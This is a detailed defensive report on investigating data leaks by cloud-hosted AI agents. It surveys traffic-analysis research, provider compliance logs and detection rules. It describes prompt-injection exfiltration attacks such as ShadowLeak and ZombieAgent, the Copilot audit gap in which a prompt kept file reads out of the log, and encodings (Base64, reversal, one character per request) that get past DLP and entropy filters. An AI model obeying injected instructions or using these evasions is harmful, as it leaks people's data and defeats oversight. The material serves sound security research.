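A company that does not decrypt its traffic to the provider can still measure the size and timing of the packets. Assistants usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a small, constant amount to the length of each piece, so packet sizes roughly track the length of the text. The gaps between packets depend on how fast the model writes and how long it waits for its tools.

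Researchers mostly study this as a privacy problem in which the eavesdropper is an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi. The customer's network team can measure the same things as these eavesdroppers.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to server-side browsing. Its system, AgentPrint, identifies custom GPTs from the encrypted traffic between OpenAI and the user. The GPTs' built-in tools run on OpenAI's servers. The researchers first asked each GPT what it could do, then used the answers to write prompts that would make it use its tools, since a casual question might produce only ordinary chat. They divided each recorded conversation into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each direction, and trained a neural network on the counts.

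Traffic patterns varied by tool. A web search produced bursts during retrieval and again during the summary. A diagram tool sent a description, then traffic paused while an outside service drew the picture.

AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 for identifying which of 50 GPTs a user was talking to, and 0.924 for sorting conversations into five types of behaviour. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Both figures come from a test in which every conversation belonged to a known GPT. When users could also talk to GPTs outside the monitored set, the median F1 score for identifying the 50 stayed above 0.80.

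This would be harder on an office network. The researchers assumed that each user talked to one agent at a time and that the observer could separate that traffic from other browsing. They also chose 50 GPTs from a catalogue that, by their count, had 755,297 in October 2024.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect the subject of a conversation instead. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed the traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated Quora questions. They then used three kinds of classifier to try to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing.

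The best classifier's score ranged from 71% for one of Amazon's models to almost 100% for Mistral Large. A score of 100% would mean the classifier ranked every money-laundering conversation above every unrelated one.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 of the models, if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the subject, an observer could find a fifth of those conversations without a single false alarm. That projection goes well beyond the data, because the main test had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model. At that ratio, one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations would make half of all alarms wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

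After the problem was reported, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length padding to streamed answers. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The padding protects employees from eavesdroppers, but it also makes the traffic less informative to their employer.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, reported some of the highest figures. Their classifier identified the model in use (out of ten) with 97.7% accuracy, the kind of prompt the user had sent (out of six) with 76.7%, and the kind of task a team of agents was working on (out of ten) with up to 90.7%. But the researchers ran open models on their own server, and every agent in the team experiments used the same small Llama model. The results show that different work produces different traffic, but they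 are weak evidence of how accurate such a classifier would be for ChatGPT or Claude on a busy company network.

A security team cares more about whether an agent is doing something harmful. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods on this problem. They recorded 3,114 tasks run by agents on machines they controlled, including attacks on a practice website and attempts to write malicious code.

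Only 20 of the 209 tasks in the test set were malicious, so a method that never raised an alarm would have been right 90% of the time. All 13 methods were right more often than that, but seven of them missed more than half of the malicious tasks. Four methods caught nearly all the website attacks but none of the malicious coding or attempts to escape a sandbox. The website attacks were easier to spot because the agent's own machine sent the hostile traffic. With server-side browsing, that traffic would leave from the provider's network, and the customer would lose this clue as well. In all the malicious tasks, the user had asked for the harmful work, so the results don't show how well the methods would detect a hijacked agent.

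The same study gives an example of why traffic analysis does not reveal a destination. Li and colleagues recorded a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to a DeepSeek model. When the model's provider ran a web search for the agent, the agent mostly exchanged traffic with that provider. When the agent fetched a page itself, the recording also contained a DNS lookup and a download from the site.

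Observers can often recognise a website from its encrypted traffic, even when the user connects through Tor, because the page's data still travels to the user's machine. In server-side browsing, that data stops at the provider. The user's machine receives the model's output, perhaps after a pause that many different pages could cause. ShadowLeak needed only one extra page request in a research task that might make dozens. ZombieAgent's 40 requests might cause a longer or more regular delay, but none of these studies tested for that. Even if a classifier detected the delay, it would not give the investigator an address to look up.

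An investigator can use these methods only if the company was already capturing packets, because firewalls usually log the total volume of a session and not the size and timing of each packet. Canale and Soulis point out that the company would also need trained classifiers, which would produce a probability and not the name of a program or user. A company that decrypts the session can read the prompt and the answer, so it has little need for these methods.

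Traffic analysis may also reveal more about staff than the company has reason to know. Zhang and colleagues guessed people's type of occupation from the mix of GPTs they used. For 49 real users, the right category was among the top three guesses, out of 12 categories, about 69% of the time.

### Traces on the employee's laptop

A laptop can hold detailed evidence of an agent that runs on it. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector that combines evidence from running programs, network connections, installed software, configuration files and Windows' own traces of past activity. It compares this evidence with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. It reports a probable agent when a program is connected to a known AI service and has also started a command shell, through which it can act on the machine.

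The two behaviour-only rules that Canale and Soulis tested alongside the detector also flagged a routine software installation, and about three in ten of their alarms on the main test were false. The detector's lack of false alarms overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test.

The detector leaves out cloud agents. It also ignores browser connections, on the grounds that the company's web proxy already covers them. An employee who opens ChatGPT in Chrome and starts a research task would therefore not appear in its findings.

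A desktop app leaves more evidence of an employee's use. On Canale's workstation, a scan with administrator rights showed that Claude Desktop had last run 18 days earlier. A similar trace could help an investigator check an employee's account of when they used the assistant. Such traces need careful interpretation, because the same scan listed background services of two AI apps as active, and those services run even when nobody is using the app.

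Laptop records are perhaps most useful for ruling out other explanations. Suppose the investigator has the attacker's domain from the hidden instructions. If the laptop and the gateway were both recording properly and neither recorded contact with that domain, a client-side leak such as AgentFlayer is unlikely. The remaining possibilities are a leak from the provider's servers and no leak at all, and the absence of records fits both equally well.

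### Reconstructing a leak

Many companies might struggle to assemble even this much. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) reports a survey by BlackFog, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. Of the security leaders surveyed, 47% said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool, and 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. While 62% could identify the users or departments sending data to AI tools, only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left.

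The 47% figure is a poor guide to how common server-side leaks are. It does not separate hijacked agents from employees who paste in something they shouldn't, and it can include only incidents the respondents know about.

A hypothetical company uses Google Workspace and ChatGPT and does not decrypt its traffic to OpenAI. In this example, an attack like ShadowLeak still works. On Friday, a caller who knows a new employee's home address tries to persuade the payroll office to change the employee's bank details, and the company starts to investigate.

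| Time | What happened | What the company can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:52 | An email with hidden instructions arrives in an HR manager's inbox | The listed sender, recipient and time, and the instructions if a copy of the message survives | Whether an agent followed the instructions |
| Tuesday 09:10 | The manager asks ChatGPT to research the day's mail | When the laptop connected to OpenAI and how much data it exchanged | The exact prompt, unless the manager still has the chat |
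| Tuesday 09:12 | The agent starts reading the mailbox | That ChatGPT had permission, and which messages it opened if Gmail logged the reads | What the agent did with the contents |
| Tuesday 09:14 | The agent sends the new employee's name and address to the attacker | Nothing | That the request took place, where it went and what it contained |
| Tuesday 09:25 | The finished report reaches the laptop | When data arrived and how much, and the report itself if the manager kept it | Whether the agent did anything besides write the report |
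| Friday 11:30 | The caller contacts payroll | That the caller knew the address | Where the caller got it |

The investigator can show that the hostile email and the new employee's details were in the same mailbox while an authorised agent was working there, which is good reason to suspect the agent. But the caller could have bought the address from a data broker, and the company has no record that would settle the question. Decrypting the session would have added the prompt and the report, but it would not have changed the 09:14 row.

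The company can still work out the most that could have leaked. If Gmail logged every message the agent opened, and the log lists 30, then at most those 30 messages leaked from the mailbox. The investigator would have to add anything the manager had typed or uploaded, anything in ChatGPT's memory, and anything the agent could reach through other connectors. Without a log of individual reads, the company would have to treat the whole mailbox as possibly exposed.

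## What AI providers log for their customers

To fill in the 09:14 row of that timeline, the company would need a list of the full web addresses the agent opened and the time of each request. A list of domain names would not be enough, because ShadowLeak put the stolen data after the domain name. Only the provider can supply the full list. The main providers offer business customers a compliance log, a record of assistant use that administrators can download or feed into a SIEM. How many of the full addresses this log includes depends on the provider, the product and the plan. At Anthropic it can also depend on whether the employee started the task on a laptop or a phone.

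### OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform

OpenAI's log began as a tool for lawyers and auditors. *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (OpenAI, 2024) announced the Enterprise Compliance API in July 2024, more than six months before OpenAI released deep research. Workspace owners could use it to retrieve time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, memories, the settings of custom GPTs and a list of users. Eight companies had already connected their products to it, either for DLP or for eDiscovery (finding and preserving electronic evidence for legal cases). These uses depend on what employees and ChatGPT wrote to each other and don't require a list of the pages ChatGPT read.

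On 11 December 2025, OpenAI made this API part of a new Compliance Logs Platform and added logs of administrators' changes, sign-ins and Codex use. According to its *Compliance API documentation*, OpenAI added a new conversation log on 5 March 2026 and removed the old route for retrieving conversations on 5 June. A company whose software still used the old route would have stopped receiving conversations that day.

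The platform consists of append-only logs, whose entries do not change once OpenAI has written them, and the Stateful Compliance API, which returns the state of the workspace at the time of the request. An investigator would normally start with the logs, because later changes to the workspace do not alter existing entries.

The platform is available to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Customers need an admin key to retrieve the data, and OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare as a third kind of workspace that can create one. Neither page lists ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. Only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, but an ordinary administrator can grant access to some other logs, such as those for sign-ins and connected apps.

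OpenAI's overview of workspace agents, dated 29 April 2026, describes log files that each cover about ten minutes, with 99% of events appearing in a file less than 30 minutes after they happen. The system may deliver the same event more than once, so each event has an identifier that customers can use to remove duplicates.

The customer's software has to fetch the files from OpenAI. It requests a list of new files for one event type, downloads each one, and repeats this for the other types, as in the sample scripts that OpenAI (2025) published with the platform. The time between checks adds to the delay. In the hypothetical leak, an event at 09:14 would probably be available by 09:44, which is far too late to stop a web request but three days before the caller rang payroll.

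OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, which is short compared with the time an attack takes to become public. A company that began downloading them on the day Radware announced ShadowLeak would have had entries only from 19 August 2025 onward, when the attack no longer worked. The logs would also have started too late for the DNS leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox, which Check Point published 38 days after the fix. For ZombieAgent, which worked for at least 81 days, they would have covered about the last week before the fix.

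OpenAI therefore tells customers who want a longer history to download the logs continuously and store them. The download fails if the admin key stops working, which happens when the key expires, when someone revokes it, or when the person who created it leaves or loses the required role. If the owner who set up the download changes jobs and nobody notices for two months that it has stopped, the company permanently loses about a month of records. An alert for missing logs would be an easy precaution.

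OpenAI also keeps records that are not in the compliance log customers receive. Its documentation warns that customers cannot use the API to delete data that OpenAI logs internally for audit or security. The warning does not specify whether those logs include the agent's web requests.

### What a ChatGPT conversation record contains

The event types that log-collection companies list for the platform don't include one specifically for web browsing. The closest is the conversation message, which covers each employee prompt and each ChatGPT answer.

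OpenAI defines the format of these records in its Admin API reference, which is now public. In the spring of 2026, readers had to log in to an Enterprise or Edu workspace to see the API documentation, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help article. Companies that build software to collect the logs have also published descriptions of the fields. One is Elastic, whose search software many companies use as a SIEM. Its ChatGPT Enterprise documentation includes sample records processed in September 2026.

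According to Elastic, the record of a conversation message includes the employee's identity, the time, the text, and the conversation's title and identifier. One field marks temporary chats. OpenAI says the log also includes messages from chats that an employee has locked with a PIN. The record of an answer can also include the tools ChatGPT used and the URLs the answer cites.

*ChatGPT Compliance*, from the log-analysis company Sumo Logic, includes a sample record dated March 2026. The record contains an answer about business risks and lists "browser" and "python" as the tools used. Its citations give two full web addresses, one for a risk framework and one for an incident report. The record does not show how many pages the browser opened, in what order it opened them, or what code Python ran.

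Neither Elastic's list nor Sumo Logic's sample has a field for pages that ChatGPT opened but did not cite. If a research task opened 40 pages and cited 12, a record in this format would contain 12 addresses and the word "browser". It would have timestamps for the finished message but not for each page. An attacker's page would appear only if ChatGPT cited it, and an attacker has good reason to avoid being cited.

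The descriptions from Elastic and Sumo Logic are good evidence but not conclusive, because neither company wrote the log format. Elastic's list is incomplete, since it lacks the attached files, project names and document quotations that appear in Sumo Logic's sample. OpenAI's own reference could define a field that both companies left out. A customer can check by putting two test pages on its own server and asking ChatGPT to read both but cite only one. If the server's log shows both pages and the compliance log shows only the cited one, the compliance log omitted a page that ChatGPT read but did not cite.

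OpenAI can produce a fuller list in at least one other product. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* reports one developer's tests, in which a company building its own assistant on OpenAI's developer API can request the sources used in a web search as a separate part of the response. Those sources may not match the full set of pages an agent opened, but the feature suggests that OpenAI could give ChatGPT's business customers more than the citations.

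### Connectors, Codex and workspace agents

OpenAI records connector use in much more detail than browsing. The app log has one entry for each request ChatGPT sends to a connected service and another for the response. Elastic's sample entry, for a search of a company's Slack messages, includes the exact query (messages in the general channel after 14 July) and the limit of 20 results. It also includes the employee's email address, their approximate location and an identifier for the conversation.

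The response entry has a field for the raw output that the service returned. This could fill much of the gap left by Gmail's own logs. If the app log contains the full output of each mailbox search, the company can work out exactly which messages reached the model. A separate app authentication log records when each employee connected or disconnected a service.

The detail in app logs creates a privacy problem inside the company. OpenAI allows only workspace owners to grant access to conversation messages, but an administrator may be able to grant access to app logs. Someone who is not allowed to read an employee's chats might be able to read the emails that ChatGPT retrieved during them. OpenAI warns on its admin keys page that individual logs can contain sensitive information.

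Codex, the coding agent, has a similarly detailed log. Elastic lists fields for the full prompt and answer, the input and result of each tool call, and the decision to approve or deny a suggested call. It also lists fields for the network-access policy before and after someone changes it. If Codex runs a command to download a web page, the page's address should be in the logged tool input.

This log records the inputs Codex gave its tools, not the network connections that followed. If Codex writes and runs a program whose destinations are determined as it runs, the logged input might be only the command that started the program. Check Point's DNS leak worked in much this way, although it used ChatGPT's code container rather than Codex.

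Workspace agents, the shared agents that teams can run on a schedule, are harder to assess. OpenAI's list of logged events for them includes the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, connector calls, use of skills (packaged instructions for a task), and changes to triggers. OpenAI also logs each time an agent reads, writes or deletes something in its memory, which would be useful after an attack like ZombieAgent. Elastic's field for these memory events holds the path of the memory file.

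OpenAI's list of events does not include opening a web page. But OpenAI promises "traces for every run of every agent" through the Compliance API, without explaining what a trace contains. A full trace would normally include every tool call, and so perhaps the address of every page the agent opened. Customers have good reason to ask OpenAI what the traces contain before they use workspace agents.

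| OpenAI log | What it covers | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation messages | Prompts, answers, names of tools used | Those cited in the answer |
| App log | Requests to connectors and their responses | Any that are part of a request or response |
| App authentication log | Connecting and disconnecting services | None expected |
| Codex log | Prompts, answers, tool inputs and results, settings | Any that are part of a tool call |
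| Codex security log | Results and settings of code security scans | None expected |
| Workspace-agent log | Runs, messages, connector calls, memory, triggers | Possibly in the run traces |
| Authentication and audit logs | Sign-ins and administrators' changes | None expected |

A customer's collection software may not support every log that OpenAI makes available. Cribl's *OpenAI Compliance Logs Source*, the manual for a product that collects and routes logs, does not list the workspace-agent log among its supported types. It does list a log for ChatGPT's spreadsheet plugin, which Elastic doesn't have. Cribl also limits organization-level accounts to the two app logs, but OpenAI's 2025 sample scripts include one that downloads sign-in logs for an organization. The documents may differ only because of their dates, but a company that collects logs at the organization level should check that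 it is getting all the ones it expects.

The logs also have smaller gaps. ChatGPT's record mode transcribes meetings, and OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* explains that the Compliance API includes new transcripts but not imported older meetings. Administrative records are kept in several places. OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* describes separate audit logs for a workspace and for the organization's whole account. The developer platform has its own audit log, which OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes as an immutable record of administrative activity.

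Immutable records can still be incomplete. An undated incident report on OpenAI's status page describes a fault in the developer platform's audit log that affected events such as creating API keys and adding users. OpenAI could restore the events but not the details of who performed them, because it had not kept those details elsewhere. The fault did not involve browsing records, but it shows a weakness in relying on a log that only the provider can produce.

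### Anthropic's two records of Cowork

Anthropic introduced its own Compliance API in August 2025. Companies could retrieve employees' ordinary chats with Claude, but when Anthropic released Cowork at the start of 2026, it warned businesses that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports.

Anthropic closed much of this gap later in 2026. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers that covers Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and Claude Code on the command line and desktop. Customers can now retrieve a transcript of each session with prompts, answers and the content of tool calls. The tool calls include web calls and those made through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

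The web calls are the important addition because each fetch call includes the page's address, so a complete transcript should contain the address even if Claude never mentions the page in its answer. That would be an advantage over OpenAI's conversation messages. But Anthropic's announcement does not list individual fields, and "web" might cover the fetch tool without covering every page Claude visits by clicking through a browser. The test with two pages on the company's own server would work here too.

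The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and Claude Code accessed through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. It also excludes sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which resell access to Claude. A company could therefore have full transcripts for developers who use Claude Code on their laptops and none for those who use it in a browser. This gap is awkward for monitoring server-side activity because a browser session leaves less evidence on the laptop.

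Customers also need a separate Compliance Access Key to retrieve session transcripts. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an ordinary admin key gives access to only one part of the Compliance API, a log of events called the Activity Feed. Even that works only if the company turned on the Compliance API before creating the admin key.

Anthropic's second record of Cowork is a live stream of events that uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements between systems. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the stream as suitable for security monitoring and incident investigation. It is available on Team as well as Enterprise plans, but Anthropic sends nothing until an administrator enters the address of a server to receive it. The customer decides how long to keep the events it receives.

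By default, the events contain only metadata. The customer can see that Claude used a tool, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether the employee approved it. All events that result from one prompt share an identifier, so an analyst can put them in order. But the events omit the tool's inputs, including the address in a web fetch. To record the address, the customer has to turn on content capture by sending a policy to employees' computers through its device management system.

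The policy applies to sessions that start in Claude Desktop, whether they run on the laptop or in the cloud. Sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app, and scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, always send only metadata, regardless of the policy. For example, if an employee asks Cowork in Claude Desktop to check a supplier's website, the company's SIEM can receive the full address within moments, but it receives only a tool name and a duration if the employee makes the same request in the mobile app.

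Only Enterprise customers can retrieve the missing content later through the Compliance API, because Anthropic doesn't make session transcripts available to Team customers. Cloud sessions are on by default only for Team customers, so they are the most likely to have employees running Cowork in the cloud, but they have the weaker record of it.

A software update can also reduce what a company receives. If the company has not set a policy, some older versions of Claude Desktop include prompts, answers and tool inputs in the stream. After an update, the same laptops send only metadata. A security team that built its alerts on the old default would keep receiving events, but without the addresses. Anthropic had sound privacy reasons for the change, since tool inputs may include passwords or personal data, but companies that want the content now have to ask for it explicitly.

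### Microsoft Copilot and the missing files

Microsoft records Copilot use in Purview, its suite of tools for compliance and data protection. As of 2025, an audit record for a Copilot exchange listed the employee, the time, the Office app and the files or messages that Copilot used. It did not include the text of the prompt or the answer. Microsoft stored that text in the employee's mailbox, where the company could find it with an eDiscovery search. Microsoft kept standard audit records for 180 days, six times as long as OpenAI keeps its compliance logs.

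The audit record also listed Bing web search among the plugins Copilot had used when it searched the web. Like "browser" in ChatGPT's log, this entry shows that Copilot used a web tool but does not identify a destination.

For part of 2025, Microsoft's audit record of the files Copilot read was incomplete. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported to Microsoft on 4 July that Copilot could summarize a file without the file appearing in the record. He only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. The exchange was still logged, but without a reference to the file.

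This required no technical skill, and Korman found that it could also happen by accident. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential documents, leaving a much thinner trail than by opening them directly. Microsoft fixed the fault in mid-August 2025. It told Korman it did not plan to inform customers or issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track software flaws. Korman published his account on 19 August and then learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

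The number of audit records that omit a file Copilot read is unknown. Customers can't search for the affected records, because they look much the same as records of exchanges in which Copilot read no file. Companies in regulated industries may have relied on the audit records to show who had seen a patient's file or a draft merger agreement.

Microsoft has not explained the cause in detail, but what it logged seems to have depended on what Copilot showed the employee. ChatGPT's conversation records may have a similar weakness by design, if they list only the web pages that an answer cites. In both cases, a malicious instruction that changes the visible answer could also change the log.

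### Google's separate logs for Gemini

Google spreads the evidence across several tools. In 2025 it added an audit log, which administrators can search or export, for Gemini in its Workspace office programs. The log mainly records use, with fields that include the employee, the program, the type of action (such as summarizing or generating text) and the feature involved. It does not contain the prompt, and its main fields do not include a web address.

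Vault, Google's tool for retaining and searching business data, can search and export employees' chats in the Gemini app. An investigator can find the messages Gemini opened in the Gmail log, under the "message content accessed" event. Together, these sources can show when an employee used Gemini, what they asked, and which emails Gemini read.

Google thus gives customers a better record of the data that went into the assistant than of the web pages it visited. Gmail and Drive already had audit logs, so Google could record Gemini in them as another reader, but web pages outside Google's services have no such log for customers to search.

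### Manus and a record for each tool call

Manus is a general-purpose agent that runs on its provider's servers and carries out long tasks such as research and data analysis. Its audit log is organized by tool call, while ChatGPT's conversation log is organized by message. Manus' *Record format* defines four kinds of event: user messages, agent replies, tool calls and tool results. If the agent opens 40 pages with 40 calls, the log should have 40 pairs of entries, each with its own time.

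Customers can receive these events as an OpenTelemetry stream or export them as a file, with the same values in either format. Each event includes a turn identifier, so an analyst can connect a user's request to every tool call that followed. Another field records whether the request came from the Manus web app or from a messaging service such as Slack.

The basic record contains the tool's name and fields for the size of an event's content in bytes. The call's arguments and results are in an optional payload, which the customer has to request when creating an export. For a browser tool, the arguments should include the address, so without the payload the customer can see that the tool was used but not which addresses it visited.

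Manus removes some secrets from the payload before storing or sending it, replacing the value of any field whose name contains a word such as "token", "password" or "credential" with a redaction mark. This makes it harder for an attacker who gets into the SIEM to collect the company's passwords from the audit log.

However, the rule depends on the field's name, not on what the value looks like. If an agent added a password to the end of a web address, the password would probably remain visible, because its field would have a name like "url". That happens to help anyone investigating a leak like ShadowLeak. But if the agent submitted the same password through a tool with a separate field called "password", the log would show that something was sent but not what it was.

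### How the logs compare

No provider here clearly promises customers the full address of every page its agent opens. Manus' payloads and Anthropic's session transcripts come closest, because both include the content of tool calls. The published descriptions of ChatGPT's conversation records suggest that those records do not include the full addresses. Microsoft and Google keep records the longest, but their records are most useful for showing which company files and messages the assistant read.

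The table shows the position at the dates given. The Manus page has no date.

| Log | Plans | What it covers | Delay | Kept for | Full address of every page opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Enterprise and Edu (2026) | Chats, connectors, Codex, workspace agents, administration (September 2026) | 99% of events within 30 minutes (April 2026) | 30 days (2026) | Chats: apparently only cited pages (September 2026). Workspace agents: unclear (April 2026) |
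| Anthropic Compliance API, Cowork and Claude Code | Enterprise, in beta (2026) | Prompts, answers, web and MCP tool calls (2026) | No figure in the announcement (2026) | No figure in the announcement (2026) | Probably, as part of web tool calls (2026) |
| Anthropic OpenTelemetry stream, Cowork | Team and Enterprise, off until configured (2026) | Prompts, tool calls, file access, approvals (2026) | Real time (2026) | As long as the customer chooses (2026) | Only with content capture, for sessions started in Claude Desktop (2026) |
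| Microsoft Purview audit, Copilot | Microsoft 365 business customers (2025) | Copilot exchanges and the files used (2025) | No guaranteed time (2025) | 180 days as standard (2025) | Shows that Copilot used Bing, not where it went (2025) |
| Google Workspace logs, Gemini | Workspace customers, with differences by edition (2025) | Use of Gemini features, Gmail messages opened (2025) | Varies by log (2025) | Six months for most logs (2025) | Not among the main fields (2025) |
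| Manus audit log | Not part of the record format (undated) | Messages, replies, tool calls, tool results (undated) | Streamed, or exported on request (undated) | Not part of the record format (undated) | Probably, if the customer requests the payload (undated) |

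## How well a leak can be found in the logs

Suppose a customer has a better log than any provider clearly promises. It records the full address of every page the customer's agents opened, with the time, the employee's name and an identifier for the run (one task, from request to answer). A leak like ShadowLeak would be one line in that log, and the security team would have to pick it out from the rest.

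Security teams look for leaks in the logs with detection rules, which raise an alert when an entry meets some condition. The attacks disclosed so far suggest four conditions: a domain that the company's agents have never contacted, an encoded string in the address, many near-identical requests to one site, and a request soon after the agent has read something sensitive. Harmless browsing regularly meets all four too, so these rules also raise false alarms.

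### What a detector would look for

The company's agents have probably never visited the server an attacker uses to receive data, so a rule that flags first visits could catch a leak. But the rule would probably also raise alerts on most research tasks, because agents often visit unfamiliar sites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that research agents visited 70 to 140 domains for each query. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules in security operations centres, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload. An attacker can also avoid the rule by renting space on a service the company already uses, as the AgentFlayer researchers did with Azure storage.

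The usual test for encoded text is Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are. Each distinct character that makes up a share p of the string contributes −p log₂ p, and the sum of these terms is the entropy in bits per character. Lan and colleagues tried a rule that blocks any parameter longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n, so a value of 16 characters or fewer never triggers this rule.

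The rule can also fail on longer values. It would block an ordinary web search for "supplier payment terms 2026 comparison", which scores 4.01, but allow the paper's sample secret, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, which scores 3.85.

Legitimate software also produces a lot of encoded text. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) examined 35 million DNS lookups from one day at a national research laboratory. In 76,523 of them, the part before the registered domain was at least 100 bytes long. Its examples of harmless lookups include long, opaque codes sent to Spotify and to a backup service. Web addresses have even more room for such codes, in session identifiers and signed download links.

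A rule that counts requests to each site might catch an attack like ZombieAgent, which sent one character per request, but it would also flag an agent that pages through a supplier's catalogue. Paxson and colleagues developed a more careful method for DNS. They compressed each computer's daily lookups for each registered domain and used the compressed size as an upper limit on how much information the computer could have sent. On company networks, a threshold of 4 kB a day led to only one or two investigations a week, and the method cannot miss a leak above the threshold to a single domain. It can miss a smaller leak, such as a 40-character name and address, which takes up about 40 bytes, or a hundredth of the threshold. The method also doesn't cover an attacker who spreads the data over several domains.

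*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested a detector that keeps a running total across an assistant's replies. The test used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which an attacker extracted a credential a little at a time. Three detectors with no running total caught between 0% and 12% of the conversations, while the one with a running total caught 90%. It missed conversations where the leak came early and ended quickly. The prototype doesn't check the inputs to tool calls, where an agent's web addresses would be.

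The order of events might reveal more than any single address. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrated an attack in which a malicious page made an agent search a company's knowledge base and put what it found into a second web request. A customer could look for this sequence by matching connector reads with page visits from the same run. But this rule would also flag harmless runs, such as one in which an agent reads last year's contract and then opens a supplier's website to compare it with the published terms. The rule would also miss leaks of anything the employee had typed into the prompt, because the agent doesn't need a connector to read that text.

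A planted record would cause far fewer false alarms. The company could put a fictitious employee in its HR files. Nobody has a reason to send that name to a website, so a web address containing it would be strong evidence of a leak. Chauhan and Revankar planted fake credentials in the model's input. A simple text check for them raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but caught only 30% of attacks. If the agent can see m real secrets and k fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of taking a fake is k/(m+k), but an attacker who asks for a particular real person's details will not take the fake record.

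### One record sent in different ways

For example, the invented record "Jane Doe 000-12-3456 4 Mill Lane" contains a number in the format of a US social security number, with the prefix 000, which the US government never issues. A typical DLP pattern matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits.

In Base64, the record becomes "SmFuZSBEb2UgMDAwLTEyLTM0NTYgNCBNaWxsIExhbmU=". An agent using ZombieAgent's method would instead drop the hyphens, put the text in lower case and open 30 addresses, with endings such as j0, a1 and n2.

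| Check | Plain text, one address | Base64, one address | One character per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLP pattern | Matches the number | No match | No match |
| DLP pattern after decoding Base64 | Matches the number | Matches the number | No match |
| Entropy above 4.0 | Just over, at 4.03 | Over, at 4.7 | Values too short to trigger the rule |
| Requests to the attacker's site | 1 | 1 | 30 |

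A DLP tool that decodes Base64 would catch the encoded version, but the attacker could have the agent reverse the record before encoding it. The decoded number would then be 6543-21-000, which doesn't fit the pattern.

For the one-character version, a tool would have to recognise that the 30 requests belong together and join their last characters. Even then, the pattern still wouldn't match the result, "jane doe 000123456 4 mill lane", because the hyphens are gone. A looser pattern for any nine digits would match, but it would also match many order numbers.

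### What *Silent Egress* measured

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested both leaks and filters in February 2026. Their local test bed had a Qwen2.5 7B agent, a server for malicious pages and a server that stood in for the attacker's. They varied where they put the malicious instructions (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

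The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (about 89% in the abstract), and checks on its answers missed 95% of those leaks. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, and the paper concludes that outbound traffic is a signal without false positives. But the researchers knew which server was the attacker's, and a customer reading a log does not, so this result is little evidence of how many false alarms a real detector would raise.

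Splitting the secret clearly helps the attacker evade checks on single requests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell by 73%, from 0.967 to 0.263. Part of this drop came from failed attacks, since the agent contacted the server in only 77% of the runs with split data, compared with 99% of the others. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived. It also gives a figure of 0.158 for sensitive data anywhere in the first three requests, which cannot be right because it is lower than the figure for the first request alone.

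The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs, with the instructions in the page's body and the secret sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 0% |
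| Keyword filter | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% |

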